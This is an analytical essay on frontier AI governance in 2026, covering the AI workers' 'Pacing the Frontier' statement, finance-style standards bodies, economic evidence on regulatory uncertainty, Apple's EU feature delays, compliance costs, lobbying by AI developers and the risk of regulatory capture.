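On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reports that it had 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

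In a statement, AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, they fear that AI systems will soon automate AI research and that progress will then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but not for a slowdown now. Some wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the statement and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*).

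A sudden order to slow down would disrupt a developer's plans more than anything in SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say what would trigger one. With the tools that the employees want, officials could measure how much research a company's AI does and check that its rivals had stopped too, so they could announce in advance the level at which everyone pauses. Without such measurements, an alarmed government would probably improvise, as one did in June.

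Support from Washington is uncertain. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### Lessons from banking and money laundering

Brookings argues that international standards can bind in practice even if no treaty requires anyone to follow them, and gives two examples from finance. The Basel Committee sets standards for how much capital banks should hold, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, sets standards for controls on money laundering. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974, not after the 2008 crisis as Brookings says. A forum on AI would therefore start with no experience, while the Committee had more than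 thirty years of it before writing Basel III in response to that crisis.

The Basel standards get their force from national regulators. Suppose the Committee raised a capital requirement from 8 to 10 per cent. A bank in Frankfurt could ignore the change until the EU made it law, but then a supervisor could withdraw the bank's licence for disobeying. If an AI forum agreed on a test of hacking ability, the EU could adopt it as a technical standard under the AI Act, and the AI Office could enforce it. In the United States, CAISI has no power to make a developer take the test, so the Basel method would work least well there, even though Altman wants the United States to lead the forum.

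National adoption also takes time. The Basel Committee completed Basel III in 2017. The EU began applying most of the final part in January 2025, when American regulators had still not adopted their version. For years after the text was agreed, a bank active in both places still had no common rule to follow.

The FATF lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat their transactions as risky or refuse them. This exclusion from the market works because almost every country needs foreign banks. It would work for Altman's forum only if countries needed frontier models just as much, and they may not. Kahn reports that in July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly equals the best American models, so a country that lost access to the American models could use Kimi K3 instead.

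Exclusion could also make developers' business less predictable. The FATF lists whole countries, so an honest bank suffers when its government has weak laws. Similarly, a developer that met every standard could lose all its customers in a country whose government broke the forum's rules. The FATF usually softens this by first putting a country on a milder list with a plan for improvement, and an AI forum could do the same.

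### American leadership and China's place

SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can visit an aircraft or a nuclear plant, while companies train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. A forum could avoid part of this problem by testing finished models. Those tests would not reveal a dangerous model that a company used only for its own research. Kahn adds that a government could build such a model for its armed forces and never need the American market.

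The practical argument for American leadership is that most of the leading developers are American, so a US requirement would reach them directly. Foreign governments may find American leadership less reassuring. They learned in June that the US government could cut off their access to a model overnight, and the same administration has rejected global governance of AI. Written rules on access would help these governments only if the United States also agreed to follow them.

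The company heads differ most on China. In May OpenAI supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). By the Évian lunch, Lehane was talking about democracies. Hassabis would test Chinese models that enter the American market and hopes for a wider consensus later. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips with its members and denies them to adversaries, although he would admit any country that met its standards.

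The case for starting with allies is that they can agree sooner, while talks that include China might produce nothing for years. Altman's own example counts against leaving China out, because the IAEA has included both Washington and Moscow since 1957, even during the nuclear arms race. China is also setting up a rival organisation, so developers that sell in both blocs could face two sets of tests. Leaving China out also conflicts with the companies' position on slowing down, because Anthropic would support a pause only if Chinese developers stopped too, but Amodei's coalition would at first give them no say in the terms.

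## Does unpredictable regulation do measurable harm, and do developers act on what they ask for?

Developers often argue that unclear rules hold back investment. Economists have found that investment tends to fall when government policy becomes less certain, but they have not measured this in companies that train frontier models. They also have trouble separating the harm of unclear rules from the harm of strict ones. Some developers have fought clear rules, which is another reason to treat their argument with caution.

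### Why a company might wait

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a data centre while a legislature debates an AI law. The centre will make $4 billion if the law is lenient and lose $2 billion if it is strict, and both outcomes are equally likely. Building now is worth $1 billion on average. Waiting a year for the vote is worth $2 billion on average, because the developer then builds only if the law is lenient. So it waits, even though building now would be profitable on average.

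In this example, a heavy law that everyone can foresee would do more damage, because the company would never build. Competition also matters. If the company would lose so many customers to rivals during the year that the centre would make only $1.5 billion even under a light law, waiting is worth $750 million, so the company builds at once. Frontier developers are in a race, so they may well react less to uncertainty than most firms do.

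*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) looked for this kind of hesitation in American data. It used an index based on the share of articles in ten newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress", which rose by 135 per cent between 2006 and 2012. It then compared firms by their dependence on sales to the federal government. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, a rise of that size was associated with a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2 per cent.

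Across the whole economy, investment fell by about 6 per cent after a similar rise in the index. Baker and colleagues warn that their results are not necessarily causal, since governments also change policy in response to a weak economy. When they added a measure of consumer confidence, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by about a third, so the index probably partly reflects general bad news.

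Government contracts are a poor stand-in for AI law. The closest match in the study is uncertainty about financial regulation. Its coefficient implies that when this uncertainty doubles, the investment rate of financial firms falls by only about 0.14 percentage points. When uncertainty about health care policy doubles, the implied fall for health care firms is about 0.83 points. The effect therefore differs about sixfold between two heavily regulated industries, and no one knows how large it would be for AI developers.

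Later work finds smaller effects, but it measures companies' uncertainty about matters such as customers and suppliers as well as the law. Handley and Li analysed the reports that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission in *Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity*. They found that periods of high uncertainty cut investment rates by 0.5 per cent and roughly halved the extra investment that firms make when sales are good.

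### Unclear rules or strict ones?

Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed the research and concluded that uncertainty is far more disruptive than regulation itself. They found mixed results on regulation but fairly consistent ones on uncertainty. That is a good reason to think that uncertainty does harm, but it doesn't show that uncertainty does more harm than regulation, because an effect can be consistent and small.

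Medical devices offer a cleaner comparison. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of device to American regulators waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer for approval than the companies that followed. A delay that long costs at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to Vinals Musquera and Brennen, the delays shrink when regulators publish objective guidance, which suggests that a lack of clarity caused much of the delay.

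However, the strictness of rules also matters in the same industry. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when American regulators loosened the rules for some established types of medical device but not others. The types with looser rules saw more and better new technology, more new firms and lower prices for medical procedures. Companies already knew the rules for established devices, so greater clarity probably explains little of this.

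The largest body of evidence on technology firms concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU passed in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared industries that rely heavily on data with those that don't, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the law. In Europe's data-heavy industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU partner fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the others.

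An earlier version of the study covered 97,717 deals, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). European deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to American deals, while deals by European investors did not fall significantly. American investors increasingly joined European ones as junior partners, and their retreat eased over time.

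A European start-up had the same duties under the GDPR whoever funded it, so if strict duties had simply made start-ups worse investments, European investors should have invested less too. The results suggest that unfamiliarity with the law was part of the problem. But European investors may have had fewer alternatives, and the recovery could mean that start-ups had found cheaper ways to comply.

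Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, finds that most studies of the GDPR report harm to firms, but explains why the size of that harm is hard to measure. The law also covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, so there is often no unaffected group to compare with. Enforcement also varied between countries. By September 2022, one public list had 496 fines from Spain and 115 from Germany, a much larger country.

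There is less research on AI rules themselves. In an October 2025 survey, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, largely on data handling and safety checks, while 60 per cent had made no such changes (Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). These developers were describing the effect of demanding rules rather than unpredictable ones, and the rules may have been meant to stop some of the lost features. An older study, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, found that managers who received information about AI regulation gave more weight to safety and privacy but were less keen to adopt AI. They too were mostly reacting to rules rather than to uncertainty about them, and they were AI's customers rather than its developers.

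We can infer the direction of the effect on frontier developers but not its size, because the GDPR studies mostly concern start-ups looking for their next round of funding. A company that has already committed billions of dollars to computing power has far more lawyers and different reasons to wait.

### Features withheld from Europe

Apple has delayed AI features in the EU twice and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) both times. The DMA is a competition law, separate from the AI Act, that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms.

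In June 2024 Apple said that "regulatory uncertainties" would keep its new Apple Intelligence features out of the EU that year, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). But Apple also objected to what the EU's Digital Markets Act required. *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, quotes Apple's concern that its duties under the Act could force it to "compromise the integrity of our products". The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

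The second delay began in June 2026 and has no end date. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that the company's new assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple said officials wanted it to give every rival assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. Apple had proposed making Siri AI available while it spent 18 months introducing a system that would sit between rival assistants and the device.

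A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products and that the decision was "Apple's only". He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, which would have denied rival assistants an equal chance, and compared this to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit (Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The comparison is a little unfair, because a driver can see what the speed limit is, while Apple and the Commission disagree about what safe and equal access involves. In August, Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, reported that a Commission question-and-answer page also differed considerably from Apple's account.

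By 2026 the dispute was mainly about how much the rule demanded. Apple had spent months in talks with officials, knew they had rejected its proposals and thought their terms dangerous, so clearer wording would not have changed its mind. The AI Act was probably not the obstacle either, because Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs. The assistant will also be missing in China, according to Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, and the DMA doesn't apply there.

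Privacy law may delay language models more widely. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) attributed slower launches to data protection rules, which are older and broader than the AI Act. The best examples of unclear rules delaying a frontier model come from the United States. Government interventions there in the summer of 2026 interrupted one launch and postponed another, and there was no published test that either company could have passed in advance.

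### What compliance might cost

Developers rarely publish what they spend on complying with frontier AI laws, and reliable outside estimates are hard to find. A rough calculation can still show for which companies the cost would matter. The invented figures below assume that a smaller developer needs 40 people at $400,000 each and $4 million for auditors and evaluators, while a larger one needs 60 people and $6 million.

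| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $600 million | $20 billion |
| Yearly AI research and training | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly compliance cost | $20 million | $30 million |
| Share of revenue | 3.3% | 0.15% |
| Share of research and training | 2% | 0.3% |

Even if the true costs were three times these estimates, they would barely affect the larger company. Delay could easily cost it more. If a new model would add $2 billion a year to its revenue, a two-week wait would cost it about $77 million in revenue, more than twice its yearly compliance bill. Such a company has good reason to care more about a regulator's timetable than about the amount of paperwork.

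The smaller company pays less in dollars but about 20 times as much relative to its revenue, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Both need a safety framework, a way to report incidents and someone who understands the EU's rules.

### What the companies did while legislators were drafting

A company that cared only about predictability would support clear bills, even strict ones. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was fairly clear. Its main unclear provision, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, banned using a model in ways that could create an "unreasonable risk" of grave harm. OpenAI's opposition to the bill was consistent with its request for a single set of federal rules, but no such rules were available.

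According to Fortune (2024), Anthropic's negotiations led to amendments clarifying that a company would not be punished unless its model harmed the public. Anthropic then declined to explicitly support or oppose the final text in its letter to the governor. The amendments gave developers more freedom but not more certainty. An official who can act before any harm occurs has to explain what a company is doing wrong while there is still time to fix it. Under the amended bill, a company might have learned that its precautions were inadequate only after a disaster.

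Both companies were friendlier to the lighter bills that followed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature's final vote. In a letter to Governor Newsom that August, OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with the EU's Code, or a testing agreement with the federal government, in place of the state's own requirements. That request was about consistency, since it would have let a company do the work once. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, writes that OpenAI once fought the California law it now wants to toughen.

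Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. By December, when the governor signed it on the promise of less demanding requirements, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it and repeated their calls for a federal law.

The pattern fits a preference for light rules at least as well as a preference for predictable ones. OpenAI resisted the strict bill and became more supportive of the lighter ones, and Anthropic's support also grew as the requirements got lighter. Their positions in 2026 are harder to explain this way, because OpenAI has asked for compulsory audits and Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block its products. But several states had passed laws by then, so having no rules was no longer realistic.

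Developers that ask for stable rules while lobbying for late changes can also make the law less predictable for everyone, including themselves. European firms, for example, spent a year guessing whether the "stop the clock" campaign would succeed.

### Political money on both sides of preemption

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a national framework that would override state AI laws, and it chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind RAISE, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

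Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress passes strong rules.

Anthropic gave company money to a group whose position closely matches its own, while Brockman gave his own money. OpenAI is not responsible for how its president spends his money, so it would be wrong to add his donations to the company's lobbying budget or to treat an attack on Bores as OpenAI's policy. But a state legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill may still worry about facing similar attacks.

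Stan argues that Brockman's spending and OpenAI's praise for state legislation "stop contradicting each other" once you add the company's request for mandatory federal rules. Stan thinks the consistent concern is "who holds the pen". This seems partly right, since OpenAI wants federal law to eventually replace the states' frontier safety rules. But it also asked California to strengthen SB 53 in the meantime, which is hard to explain if it only wants to stop states from regulating.

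### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. A common worry about capture is that large companies support costly rules because small ones can't afford them. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

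Evidence from other laws supports the economic half of this argument. Johnson's review found that the GDPR hurt smaller firms more and increased concentration among companies that supply data services. Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a study of 61 countries, which found that firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8 per cent of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while big IT service providers had no significant decline. In Rogers's study of medical devices, small and inexperienced firms gained the most from looser rules.

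The usual reply is that frontier laws exempt small developers, while the GDPR largely does not. A start-up with $5 million in revenue and a modest model has no obligations under SB 53. The history of SB 1047 also counts against the capture argument. The bill would have applied only to the largest developers, yet critics called it a plot by big AI companies, several of which then opposed it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, argued that this proved the critics exactly wrong.

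It did prove them wrong about that bill. But a company that prefers no rules to strict ones can still try to shape rules to its advantage once they look inevitable. The revenue thresholds Anthropic proposed are better evidence that it isn't trying to burden smaller rivals. In 2025 it suggested a threshold of about $100 million, and a year later it raised the figure to $500 million. A company trying to burden smaller rivals would have lowered it. Anthropic has also supported evaluations every four months in Massachusetts, which would cost it money and spare nearly every start-up.

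But thresholds don't protect everyone. The EU's heaviest duties depend on computation and have no minimum revenue, so they apply even to a young company that trains one very large model. A company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million would cross the American threshold and, on the invented figures above, could spend the whole increase on compliance. Mid-sized companies that might otherwise catch up with the leaders are the most exposed, and these are the rivals a leader would worry about.

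The proposed standards bodies carry a greater risk of capture than the statutes do. Under Hassabis's plan, whether a model needs testing would depend on its benchmark scores, regardless of its developer's size. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write the tests through their own Standards Authority, they could unintentionally favour methods that suit their own models, and rivals would then have to pass tests designed around those models. Independent board members and published methods would reduce this risk, but the companies would still provide most of the funding.

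Lawmakers have sometimes encouraged the companies to work together. On 3 September 2026, Bores and four other sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California laws published an open letter to the frontier laboratories (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). After reports of AI agents hacking real companies, they asked the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify that they kept to it. The sponsors wrote that the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

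The letter fits poorly with the simplest version of the capture argument, because the people asking the leading companies to agree on common limits had written the laws that regulate them. But an agreement among the leaders could also protect their position, which a critic of capture might fear. If the limits applied to every company, today's ranking could last much longer, whereas if they applied only to the leaders, their rivals would catch up. The sponsors addressed "all frontier AI laboratories" but did not say which companies they meant.
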